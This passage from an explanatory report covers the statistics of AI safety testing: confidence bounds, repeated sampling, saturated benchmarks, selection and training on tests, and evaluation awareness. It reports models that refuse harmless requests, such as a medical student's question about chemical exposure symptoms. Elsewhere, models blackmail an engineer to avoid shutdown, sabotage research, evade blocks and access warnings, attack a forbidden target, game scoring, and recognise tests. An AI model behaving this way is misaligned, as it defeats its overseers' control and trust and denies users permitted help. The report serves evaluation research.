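The weighted sum needs a failure rate for ordinary prompts, where a test may find no failures at all. This doesn't mean that the rate is zero. Suppose the model fails on each trial with probability *p*, independently of the other trials. The chance that *n* trials all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set this chance to 5%:

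(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *n* × *p* ≈ 3 and

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a model passes all *n* tests, the upper 95% confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the true failure rate were higher, a run with no failures would happen less than 5% of the time.

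After 600 clean answers, the bound is 0.5%, or 500 failures per 100,000 prompts. With 1,000 items, the minimum Anthropic suggests for a simple test, the bound falls to 0.3% if every answer is clean. To claim a failure rate under 1 in 100,000, a developer needs about 300,000 clean trials. A single failure raises the number of trials needed to about 474,000, because the 3 in the formula becomes 4.74.

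A model can get a perfect score on a small test set despite a much higher failure rate. If OpenAI's extremism set has 53 prompts, as its published scores suggest, then GPT-5.3 Instant's perfect score in May was compatible with a failure rate of up to about 5.7%. When OpenAI retested the model in August, it scored 0.943, a failure rate of 5.7%. OpenAI may have changed the model or the test, but chance alone could account for the difference.

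Littlewood and Strigini were writing about systems with far stricter requirements, such as aircraft controls that may fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. They preferred a Bayesian calculation, which combines the test results with the observer's prior belief. For an observer with no prior belief either way, the chance that a system survives another *t* hours after *t*₀ hours without failure is

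*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

When *t* equals *t*₀, this is one half. Claiming an even chance of surviving a billion hours therefore requires a billion hours of failure-free testing, or more than 100,000 years. An observer who tests for only a thousand hours and wants to claim an even chance of surviving a million essentially has to believe the claim before testing. Littlewood and Strigini also considered other evidence, such as a developer's record on similar products and mathematical proofs about the design. They concluded that it helped, but not enough to make up for the missing test hours.

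Fixing each failure as it appears doesn't close the gap either, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, and fixing the later ones improves reliability less. Between the 40th and the 130th failure in one command-and-control system, total testing time rose nearly twelvefold, from 6,380 to 74,364 units of running time, while the estimated mean time to failure rose less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054 units. Each fix can also introduce a new fault, so the repaired program has to run for longer before people can be confident in it again. Retraining a language model to remove one failure carries a similar risk.

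Developers of language models can run trials faster and more cheaply than aircraft engineers can. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) estimates that generating and grading 11,250 answers from a small model costs about $0.95. At that rate, 300,000 answers would cost about $25, and a large company could afford them even from a model a thousand times as expensive. Grading is a bigger obstacle than cost, since even a 1% rate of false flags would leave experts with 3,000 answers to check. It is also hard to find 300,000 prompts that really differ from one another.

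### Why related prompts count for less

The rule of three assumes independent trials, but developers often enlarge a test by rewording or translating the same requests, as xAI did for Grok 4. A model that refuses a request in English will probably refuse it in French too, so the second refusal adds little information.

Survey statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size. If *n* prompts come in families of *m* related versions, and ρ is the correlation between the results of two prompts in the same family, then

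effective number of prompts = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ).

If the correlation within families (ρ) is 0, every prompt counts fully, and if it is 1, each family counts as one prompt. Suppose a test has 600 prompts, made from 20 requests with 30 versions each. With a correlation of 0.1, the 600 prompts carry about as much information as 154 independent ones, and the upper bound after a run with no failures rises from 0.5% to roughly 2%. With a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of prompts is 39 and the bound is nearly 8%.

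A run with no failures gives no information about the correlation ρ, because the developer needs some failures to see whether they cluster. The developer could estimate ρ from an older model's failures on the same prompts, but the new model's failures may cluster differently.

Systems built by different people can still fail on the same inputs. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task, hoping that one would work where another failed. Reliability improved much less than it would have if the programs had failed independently, partly because some inputs are difficult for every program. A developer who puts a filter around a model should expect the same problem. If each misses 1% of harmful requests, the two together may miss far more than 1 in 10,000, because a request that is hard for the model may well be hard for the filter.

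### The same prompt, many times

Most chatbots choose their words partly at random, so a model can refuse a request once and help with it the next time. A user who presses the "regenerate" button gets another draw. If each try has a 1% chance of failure and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one failure in 100 tries is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

This calculation applies to a single prompt with a 1% chance of failure. A 1% failure rate across a test could come from a model with that chance on every prompt, or from one that always fails on one prompt in a hundred and never on the others. Someone who picks a random prompt and tries it 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer from the first model, but only a 1% chance from the second. Telling the two models apart requires sampling each prompt more than once.

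In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 answers from five small open models to each of 313 plainly harmful requests that used no jailbreak. An AI judge labelled the answers. The table compares the share of requests that drew a harmful answer when the model answered once, with randomness switched off, and the share that drew at least one harmful answer in 10,000 random samples.

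| Model | One answer | At least one in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B looked equally safe after one answer per request but were ten points apart after 10,000. Olmo-3-7B gave no harmful answers to most of the requests, so random sampling does not inevitably produce failures.

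The judge's false flags add up in the right-hand column, as they do in OpenAI's worst-case jailbreak test. One false flag per 10,000 safe answers would be enough to mark most of the requests. If the judge had been that inaccurate on Olmo's answers, Olmo's figure would be much higher, but the judge may have been less accurate on the other models. Few users would make the same request 10,000 times, although an attacker could do it with a script.

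Broadwater tested four models, including GPT-4o, on 90 prompts from AIR-BENCH 2024, a public safety benchmark, with five prompts from each of 18 risk categories. Each model answered every prompt up to 100 times, and GPT-4o mini judged the answers. In a conventional test with three answers per prompt, the open models GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma 3N E4B scored 0.989 and 0.978, which makes them look about equally safe. With 100 answers per prompt, Broadwater calculated average failure rates of 7,821 per 100,000 queries for GPT-OSS and 19,504 per 100,000 for Gemma.

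The sample size can't explain this gap, although Broadwater concludes that testing with few samples understates risk. An average over three answers is noisier than an average over 100, but it isn't systematically higher. Scoring explains part of the gap. The benchmark gives half credit to an answer that neither clearly refuses nor gives direct help, while the failure count treats it as a full failure. But applying the half-credit rule to Gemma's 9,000 answers still gives a score of only about 0.88, so something else must have differed between the two runs. The 100,000 queries are also all prompts like those in the benchmark. If such prompts made up 0.1% of traffic, Gemma's rate would mean about 20 failures per 100,000 queries in use.

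A companion paper, Broadwater's *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), uses the same method and overlapping results, so it isn't independent confirmation. It gives the number of prompts as about 225. In the three-answer test, 81.7% of the combinations of prompt and model produced no failures, while several prompts failed all three times. Real models therefore seem to show both patterns described above, with some prompts failing reliably and others occasionally. A developer can find the first kind with one answer per prompt, but needs repeated samples to find the second. Broadwater found that estimates for most prompts stabilized after 20 to 50 samples, which is enough to measure failure rates of several percent but not rates near 1 in 10,000.

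### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Some researchers try to predict rare failures from tests that are too small to show them. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note that a model that refuses a prompt usually still has a small chance of answering it harmfully. They measure that chance for each prompt in a test, then look at how the highest chances rise as more prompts are added.

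Let *Q*(*n*) be the failure chance that only one prompt in *n* exceeds. It is roughly the failure chance of the worst prompt in a set of *n*. Jones and colleagues find that it tends to follow a power law,

−ln *Q*(*n*) ≈ *C* × *n*^(−β),

where *C* and β are constants that they fit to the ten worst prompts in the test. For example, suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a failure chance of 1 in 10,000, and the worst in 1,000 has a chance of 1 in 1,000. The left side of the formula has dropped from 9.2 to 6.9, which is a quarter. If it drops by a quarter with each further tenfold increase, the worst prompt in 10,000 will fail about 0.6% of the time and the worst in 100,000 about 2%.

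They tested the method on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, mostly with Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes, the method underestimated the worst prompt 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. A factor of ten is a wide margin for a developer who has to distinguish a rate of 1 in a million from 1 in 100,000, but 900 prompts without a failure could only have put an upper bound of 0.3% on the rate.

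The method also gives the chance of at least one failure across a whole deployment. If prompt *i* has failure chance *p*ᵢ, then

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × … × (1 − *p*ₙ).

Jones and colleagues found that the chance of at least one failure across all use can be high even when no single prompt is likely to cause one. Most of their misuse experiments tracked the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword, rather than the probability of any harmful answer. More importantly, their method assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same source. Attackers who invent a new technique after release break that assumption, and extrapolating from the old prompts will not predict their success.

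Angell and colleagues estimate the rates of rare failures by making the failures more common. They create an unsafe version of the model by altering its internal activity, then collect harmful answers from it. They weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one, so an answer that is 100 times as likely in the unsafe version counts as one hundredth of a failure. With 500 samples, they could estimate failure rates near 1 in 10,000, where ordinary sampling would usually have found no failures. The method requires access to the model's internals, which developers have for their own models but outside testers usually don't. They also found that harmless rewording can change a prompt's failure rate by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording may be badly wrong for another.

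*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare behaviours without access to a model's internals. The method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, it finds the tenth of prompts with the worst answers, searches near those for the worst tenth again, and multiplies the probabilities. Four such steps reach an event with a probability of 1 in 10,000. The method worked with as few as 200 evaluations, including on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But the behaviours measured were overlong and repetitive answers, not harmful ones, and a formula generated the prompts. The researchers caution that the results are not estimates of how common the behaviour is in deployment.

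Research on producing realistic examples of a model's rare behaviours is still young. *PosteriorBench* (November 2026) compares methods for doing this. None of the earlier training methods beat a simple baseline, which samples the model until the behaviour appears and then fine-tunes a copy of the model on those examples. That baseline needs many samples when the behaviour is very rare.

### Comparing two models on the same prompts

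A developer replacing a model may care less about the new model's exact failure rate than about whether it is worse than the old one. Giving both models the same prompts makes the comparison more precise. The exact McNemar test, which OpenAI uses for its system cards, counts only the prompts that one model passes and the other fails, because the rest don't favour either model.

Suppose a test has 200 prompts. The old model alone fails on 12 of them and the new model alone fails on 5, so the new model's score is 7/200, or 3.5 points, higher. If the two models were equally safe, each of the 17 prompts would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance of 5 or fewer heads in 17 tosses is

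(1 + 17 + 136 + 680 + 2,380 + 6,188) / 2¹⁷ = 9,402 / 131,072 ≈ 0.072.

Doubling this to include equally lopsided results in the other direction gives a *p*-value of about 0.14. Two equally safe models would differ by at least this much about one time in seven, so the improvement is weak evidence of a real difference in safety. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.5 points worse to 7.5 points better.

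On a small set, even a large change may not be statistically significant. GPT-5.5 Instant's fall on extremism may amount to only three answers, which would give a *p*-value of 2 × (1/2)³ = 0.25. For the *p*-value to fall below the usual 0.05 threshold, at least six answers would have had to get worse, a drop of more than 11 points on a set of 53 prompts. The number of prompts on which the two models' results differed probably also explains why OpenAI flagged a fall of 5.1 points for sexual content but not one of 7.7 points for hate.

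False alarms are also possible. If eight categories are independent and each is tested at a threshold of 0.05, two equally safe models would show at least one significant difference up to 34% of the time. A developer can guard against this by retesting the flagged categories on new prompts.

Significance tests of this kind start by assuming that the models are equal, so a developer that runs fewer prompts is less likely to find a problem. To show that a new model is no worse, the developer should decide beforehand how large a decline it would accept, then run enough prompts for the confidence interval to exclude anything larger. In the 200-prompt example, the developer could rule out a decline of two points but not a quarter of a point.

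### Equal pass rates, unequal harm

So far every failure has counted the same. To estimate harm, the developer has to sort failures by severity. If a failure of type *j* happens with probability *q*ⱼ per prompt and causes harm *h*ⱼ, then

expected harm per prompt = *q*₁ × *h*₁ + *q*₂ × *h*₂ + ….

Suppose two models each fail on 20 of 1,000 prompts, a pass rate of 98%. The first model's failures are all crude jokes, which count as one unit of harm each. The second model tells 19 crude jokes and once gives working instructions for a weapon, which count as 10,000 units. The second model's total is 10,019 units, about 500 times the first model's 20. These units are invented, but almost any reasonable choice would give the second model a higher total.

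Broadwater's results show how much the measured failure rate depends on the definition of failure. The table gives failures per 100,000 benchmark prompts under three definitions, each broader than the one before.

| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 5,361 | 1,262 | 4.2 |
| Also answers that don't clearly refuse | 19,504 | 1,715 | 11.4 |
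| Also gibberish | 19,504 | 7,821 | 2.5 |

GPT-OSS is safer under all three definitions, by a factor of 2.5 to more than 11. Nearly four fifths of its failures under the broadest definition are gibberish, which is annoying but rarely dangerous. Most of Gemma's failures are answers without a clear refusal, and the judge is told to include even safe, educational answers to harmful requests in that group. The first row is therefore the best guide to harm, although it still counts bad financial advice together with help for a violent crime.

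A developer can avoid choosing exact units by reporting how often failures reach each level of severity. Eshra and colleagues similarly estimate the probability that an answer exceeds a given length. A developer could do the same for harm if the safety suite's grader scored severity reliably.

The most severe failures are likely to be the rarest, and a test of ordinary size will usually miss them. If a model gives out weapon instructions once in 10,000 prompts, a test of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of finding no such answer. On the scale above, these answers cause an average of 1,000 units of harm per 1,000 prompts, fifty times the harm of the 20 crude jokes that the test would find.

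## How a score can rise while risk does not fall

A higher safety score may not mean a safer model, even when the difference is too large to be due to chance. The test may be so easy that scores near the maximum carry little information. The developer may have changed the test, built many versions of the model and released the one that scored best, or trained the model on the test's prompts or very similar material. All of this is ordinary practice and requires no bad faith, but each possibility needs its own check.

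### Scores near the maximum

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives a good picture of how much a saturated test can hide, because OpenAI ran two tests on the same four models. The standard test makes fairly direct requests for disallowed content. The newer one, Production Benchmarks, uses long conversations that look more like real use, and OpenAI made it hard on purpose. (It is the source of the challenging prompts behind many of the OpenAI scores quoted so far.)

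| Category | Test | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | o4-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent illicit behaviour | Standard | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Violent illicit behaviour | Harder | 0.817 | 0.744 | 0.845 | 0.633 |
| Nonviolent illicit behaviour | Standard | 1.000 | 0.983 | 0.991 | 0.983 |
| Nonviolent illicit behaviour | Harder | 0.692 | 0.656 | 0.658 | 0.573 |
| Sexual content involving minors | Standard | 1.000 | 0.971 | 0.990 | 1.000 |
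| Sexual content involving minors | Harder | 0.967 | 0.866 | 0.862 | 0.939 |

On violent illicit behaviour, all four models had perfect scores on the standard test, but their scores on the harder one differed by up to 21 points. GPT-4o failed on 1.7% of nonviolent requests in the standard test and 42.7% in the harder one. A later model with no failures on the standard test would have gained only 1.7 points over GPT-4o. When scores are near the maximum, the few remaining failures are also the least trustworthy, because many of them may be the grader's false flags.

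OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card* reports a "challenging" refusal test beside the standard one. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) announced that OpenAI would soon stop publishing the standard test because it "no longer provides a useful signal" of incremental changes. On the harder prompts, GPT-5's fast model was significantly better than GPT-4o at handling requests about illicit behaviour, but significantly worse on threatening hate and exploitative sexual content. OpenAI's researchers read the answers in the last category and judged them to be low-severity violations.

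Writing harder prompts doesn't always work. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic generated 140,000 new prompts, half harmful and half harmless, compared with 6,000 handwritten ones in its usual set. It disguised the intent behind the harmful requests and added long justifications to the harmless ones, which can lead a model to treat them as harmful. The new prompts are only in English, so the table compares them with the English results from the usual test.

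| Model | Harmless answers to harmful requests, usual test | Same, harder test | Refusals of harmless requests, usual test | Same, harder test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.11% | 99.18% | 0.37% | 0.04% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99.48% | 99.28% | 0.22% | 0.83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.60% | 98.40% | 0.04% | 8.50% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99.00% | 98.62% | 0.04% | 6.01% |

The new, harder set of harmful requests distinguished the models hardly better than the old set did. Opus 4.6 scored slightly higher on the new set than on the old one, though the comparison isn't exact because the new set leaves out explosives. Opus 4.5 beat Opus 4.6 by 0.10 points on the new set. With so many prompts, that difference was statistically significant, but Anthropic's qualitative review found no meaningful difference in safety.

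The harmless prompts were far more informative, because the harder test nearly reversed the usual test's ranking of the four models. Opus 4.6 went from the highest refusal rate to the lowest. Sonnet 4.5 almost never refused a harmless request on the usual test, but it refused about one in twelve on the harder one. It tended to treat a detailed explanation as an attempt to establish false legitimacy, and in one example it refused to tell a medical student the symptoms of chemical exposure.

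Public tests saturate too. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Measurement Data Bank*, a catalogue of 270 AI benchmarks that records how individual models responded to each item, labels two of the lab's safety tests as saturated. *SimpleSafetyTests* has 100 blunt requests about severe harms such as violence and self-harm. *XSTest* has 450 prompts, mixing harmless requests that sound dangerous with similar ones that are unsafe. By the rule of three, even a perfect score on *SimpleSafetyTests* would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%.

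A model can also score almost perfectly while a substantial risk remains. OpenAI dropped two tests of prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in material that the model reads) from the GPT-6 Astra card because recent models score near the maximum on them. On one of the remaining tests, Astra withstood 99.79% of attacks. If 15 independent attacks each had a 0.21% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 3% of the time. On 1,810 attacks collected by the security company Gray Swan, the estimated success rate over 15 attempts was 8.5%, even though Astra had extra safeguards in that test. Gray Swan's attacks were probably harder to withstand than OpenAI's.

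A developer can check for saturation by seeing whether the confidence intervals for its best models' scores overlap and by having experts read the remaining failures. The most direct check is to run harder prompts on the same models, as both companies did.

### Changing the test

A harder test makes differences visible again, but its scores can't be compared directly with the old ones. In the same document, GPT-4o scored 0.983 on the old test for nonviolent illicit behaviour and 0.573 on the harder one. On a chart, that would look like a collapse in safety, although the model was the same. No fixed correction would make the two tests comparable, because GPT-4o's score fell by 41 points in this category but only 6 on sexual content involving minors.

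Smaller changes can mislead in the same way. Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, Anthropic added prompts in Hindi and prompts about explosives to its usual test. When Anthropic retested Opus 4.5 for the new card, it refused 0.83% of harmless requests, while Opus 4.6 refused 0.68%. Opus 4.5 had originally refused only 0.23%, so comparing the two models' original figures would suggest that over-refusal had tripled.

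Retesting the old model therefore removes most of the problem, but some of it remains if the developer built the new test from that model's mistakes. For example, two equally safe models might each reliably fail on 10% of prompts, but on unrelated ones. If a developer gave both models 1,000 prompts that the old one had failed, the old model would score 0 and the new one 0.90. OpenAI built its challenging prompts around cases that its existing models handled badly, so they probably favour newer models, though by much less than in this example, because models from one company tend to share weaknesses. If so, the falls in GPT-5.5 Instant's scores are harder to dismiss. A developer could remove the advantage by testing both models on prompts chosen without reference to either one's failures.

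A score can also rise because of how a test awards points. OpenAI's health test, HealthBench, awards points for meeting a list of criteria, and a longer answer has more chances to meet them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 Instant scores 6.9 points higher than GPT-5.3 Instant on the professional version of the test before correction for length and 5.5 points higher after it, so about a fifth of the improvement came from writing longer answers.

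The model's settings can have a larger effect. OpenAI found that gpt-oss-120b scored 22.8 on the hard version of HealthBench at low reasoning effort and 30.0 at high effort, with no change to the model itself. HealthBench measures both the quality and the safety of medical answers, so a model that reasons better will score higher. Better medical answers may well do less harm, but the same reasoning ability could help somebody plan an attack. A developer therefore shouldn't count every such gain as progress on safety.

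*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found significant technical and conceptual shortcomings. It recommends that designers map what can and cannot be measured, and use measurement theory to connect a benchmark's aims with the world. A more modest step is to keep a public log of changes. According to the log for GPT-6 Astra, within three weeks of the model's release OpenAI had corrected its HealthBench scores for a configuration error and updated some of its alignment tests.

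### Choosing the best of many versions

Developers have long tested snapshots of a model, or checkpoints, during training. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI built its automated safety tests partly to compare checkpoints. Such testing helped Anthropic notice early in the training of Opus 4.6 that the model was refusing too many harmless requests. Anthropic traced the problem to prompts containing images and reduced it in later training.

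A developer may keep testing and adjusting a model until some version passes, then release that version. The released model is then certain to have passed, whether or not it is safe, so the pass is weak evidence of safety.

A small calculation shows how weak. Let a safe model pass the tests 95% of the time and an unsafe one 30% of the time. If the developer tests a single version, a pass favours "safe" over "unsafe" by 0.95 to 0.30, or about 3 to 1. Now let the developer try up to ten versions, and assume that its adjustments change the results only at random. If all the versions are unsafe, the chance that at least one passes is

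1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97%.

If all of them are safe, one will almost certainly pass. A pass is now only about 1.03 times as likely if they are safe as if they are unsafe, so someone who was 50% confident that they were safe would become 51% confident.

The version that passes could be safe. It could also have passed by chance, have learned to behave well only in the situations the tests contain, or be able to recognise a test.

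Luck alone can produce a respectable improvement in the score. Take 20 versions with the same true pass rate of 95%, and test each on 200 prompts with independent errors. The average version fails 10 times, and the standard error of its score is

√(0.95 × 0.05 / 200) ≈ 1.5 percentage points.

The best of the 20 will fail fewer than five times on average, for a score of about 97.6%. A system card that reported this score beside a previous model's 95% would show about half as many failures, although nothing had improved. If the developer retested the best of the 20 on 200 new prompts, its expected score would be 95%.

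Snapshots from one training run resemble one another, so the errors in their scores are correlated, and picking the highest score inflates the result less than it would if the errors were independent. With a correlation of 0.5, the winner's expected advantage from chance drops from 2.6 points to about 1.9. Using 20,000 independent prompts instead of 200 would reduce the 2.6 points to about 0.3. If some snapshots really are safer, part of the winner's lead reflects that difference. When the real differences are about as large as the chance errors, roughly half of the lead should remain in a retest.

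Picking the snapshot with the best safety score favours the developer, unlike Anthropic's cautious practice of counting every snapshot's score on dangerous capabilities.

Developers have reasonable answers to the argument about guaranteed passes. A team can probe each version with attackers who adapt to it, so there is no fixed list of prompts to pass. This makes a lucky pass less likely, although a team that releases the first version to withstand its best attackers is still selecting for a pass, only on a harder test. The team can also track which tests have shaped training and rely more on the others.

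Early snapshots of a model provide some evidence about whether it is hiding bad behaviour, because a model learning to hide it would probably have shown it at some stage when it was less skilled at hiding. This argument is weaker for models much more capable than today's, which might hide successfully from an earlier stage. Outsiders can judge how much selection has inflated a score only if the developer reports how many versions it compared and which tests influenced the choice.

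### Training on the test

Training can raise a score much more than selection can. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of safety training at Anthropic and measured which carried over beyond the tested scenarios.

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from across the industry sometimes took extreme actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues followed up with three such scenarios, in which a model could commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. Researchers call these tests honeypots because they tempt the model with an unethical way to reach its goal. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the unethical action 22% of the time on average.

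To fix this, the researchers used Claude to generate tens of thousands of similar scenarios, then fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on roughly 10,000 transcripts in which the model did not take the opportunity to misbehave. The table compares this training set with others, giving sizes in tokens (words or parts of words).

| Training data | Size | Failure rate on the honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None (original Sonnet 4) | – | 22% |
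| Similar scenarios, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, good behaviour with ethical reasoning | 29 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on good examples alone helped little, even though each one showed the model refusing a tempting shortcut very similar to those in the test. To get answers that included ethical reasoning, the researchers gave the model extra instructions about things like openness and respect for rules, then deleted the instructions before training. These answers more often explained why the shortcut was wrong.

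The advice data looks quite different from the test. In those conversations, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight. The model gives thoughtful advice but faces no dilemma itself and takes no actions. Training on this data matched the best honeypot training with about one twenty-eighth as much data.

A developer who looked only at the honeypots would rate the last two rows as equally safe. Kutasov and colleagues also ran an automated alignment assessment, which covers a broader range of misbehaviour and which the training data had not imitated. The model trained on advice had the best overall result. Training directly on honeypots didn't reduce misbehaviour on these held-out measures, and the researchers call it risky because it removes a warning sign while leaving most of the underlying problem in place.

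Two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, had some honeypot training. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell to nearly zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 or either Claude 4.6 model. These models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the cause, but it fits the experiment.

Training data that is unlike the test can still be poor. In the last step of preparing the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of the character and values it wants Claude to have. Without that step, the failure rate was 19% instead of about 1%. In separate experiments, training on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Gains from this kind of training persisted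 through later reinforcement learning.

Most of the experiments used Anthropic's mid-sized and small models. Anthropic has applied the techniques to every model it has released since Opus 4.5 and reports improvements, but it has no systematic evidence of how well they work at larger scales. It designed both the training and the broader assessment. The researchers tried many datasets and compared them on the same honeypots, so selection may explain part of the best results. A fall from 22% to 1% is far too large for selection alone to explain, but selection could explain the difference between two datasets at 1% and 2%. In one such case, the researchers said the difference was within the error bars.

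### Fixing a failure and checking the fix

Developers should still fix the failures that tests expose, because that is what tests are for. Kutasov and colleagues consider direct training sensible for some narrow faults, such as weakness to one particular jailbreak. The only aim there is to block that jailbreak, so a test full of examples of it measures success quite well. The blackmail scenario is different because it stands for a large class of situations in which a model might put its goal above ethical limits. Nobody expects Claude to face that exact scenario in use, so fixing it matters only if Claude's behavior in the rest of the class improves too.

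Developers can check whether an improvement extends beyond the test by using a held-out test, one they use neither to train the model nor to choose between versions. Suppose a model fails 20% of the time on both an ordinary test and a held-out one. After training, it fails 2% of the time on the ordinary test. If its held-out failure rate has fallen to 4%, most of the improvement has carried over. If that rate is 19%, the model has learned little beyond the ordinary test.

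OpenAI built two alignment tests for GPT-6 Astra after training was complete, so the training could not have aimed at them. One begins just after a second model has blocked a command from an agent, and the agent fails if it tries to get around the block. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 5% of runs and Astra in none. In the other, the agent meets a warning in its working environment, such as an "access denied" error. Sol looked for a way around the warning in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. This is good evidence that Astra's improvement extends beyond its training material. The 19% is also useful to OpenAI because it reveals a weakness that training had not removed.

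Another test is harder to classify because OpenAI says it built no training scenarios to imitate it, although its training did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. OpenAI created the test after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. The test sets extremely difficult hacking problems and places an easier, forbidden target nearby. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI cautions that this result provides limited evidence about other tasks. When it simulated Astra's behaviour on a broad sample of its own staff's coding tasks, Astra received about 53% fewer of the more serious flags for misaligned behaviour than Sol.

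Held-out results can also help a developer decide which ordinary tests to keep. OpenAI found that gains on the professional version of HealthBench predicted gains on other held-out tests much better than gains on the older versions did. A test whose scores rise while held-out scores stay flat is a poor guide to further training.

A held-out test becomes less informative with repeated use. If a developer sees a bad result, retrains the model and runs the test again, the results have begun to guide the training, even though none of the test's prompts entered the training data. After 20 rounds, the developer is in nearly the same position as the one that picked the best of 20 versions. Publication can also spoil a test, because models trained afterwards may have read about it. Kutasov and colleagues could be sure that their models had never read about the blackmail scenario, because the models'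 initial training predated Anthropic's account of it.

A developer therefore needs a steady supply of new tests, including at least one that it runs only on the finished model. If the model fails that test, the developer should fix the problem and then use another unseen test to check the fix.

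## When the model can tell that it is being tested

Even a test that no model has read about can still look like a test. A model that recognises it may behave better than it would with a real user, and the pass rate will then be too high. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness" and measure it in two main ways. They can show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test, which measures whether the model can tell tests from real use. Or they can search the model's answers and written reasoning for unprompted remarks about being tested, which show that the idea came up during the task.

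Awareness biases a pass rate only if it changes the model's behaviour, and neither measurement shows that it did. This change is the hardest part to measure, because researchers need to know what the model would have done if it had not suspected a test.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 drew wide attention in 2025 for its unprompted remarks about being tested. Fortune (2025) reported one exchange in which it told its testers, "I think you're testing me." Such remarks appeared in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated assessment, especially when the scenario was strange. Anthropic still considered the model safe, but took the remarks as an urgent sign that its test scenarios needed to be more realistic.

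### GPT-5.2 in tests and in real use

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured awareness of being tested in GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025. They compared it across real ChatGPT conversations, replayed conversations in which the model wrote a new final answer, and several groups of conventional tests.

Separate copies of GPT-5.2 read the transcripts. A detector judged whether each transcript came from a test or from real use. Monitors searched the model's written reasoning for explicit statements that it was in a test of its alignment (whether it does what its developer intends), and for "metagaming", or reasoning about how the work is overseen or scored.

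| Source of the transcripts | Detector answers "test" | Unprompted awareness | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real traffic | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed traffic | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Alignment tests: scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Alignment tests: reward hacking | 100.00% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100.00% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |
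| OpenAI-Proof QA | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |
| MonorepoBench (coding) | 99.51% | 0% | 16.91% |

Scheming tests check whether a model covertly works against its instructions, and reward-hacking tests check whether it cheats the scoring instead of doing the task.

The detector recognised nearly every test. Its reasoning suggested that it relied largely on obvious format cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. The real conversations it mistook for tests were mostly from users trying out the model's abilities or looking for help with school assignments. It may therefore have been recognising artificial tasks in general, which most tests contain.

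Unprompted awareness varied much more. The zeros for the capability tests are unsurprising, because the monitor was looking for remarks about alignment testing. The model's reasoning contained such remarks in 1.2% to 26.8% of alignment test runs and in about one in 5,600 real conversations.

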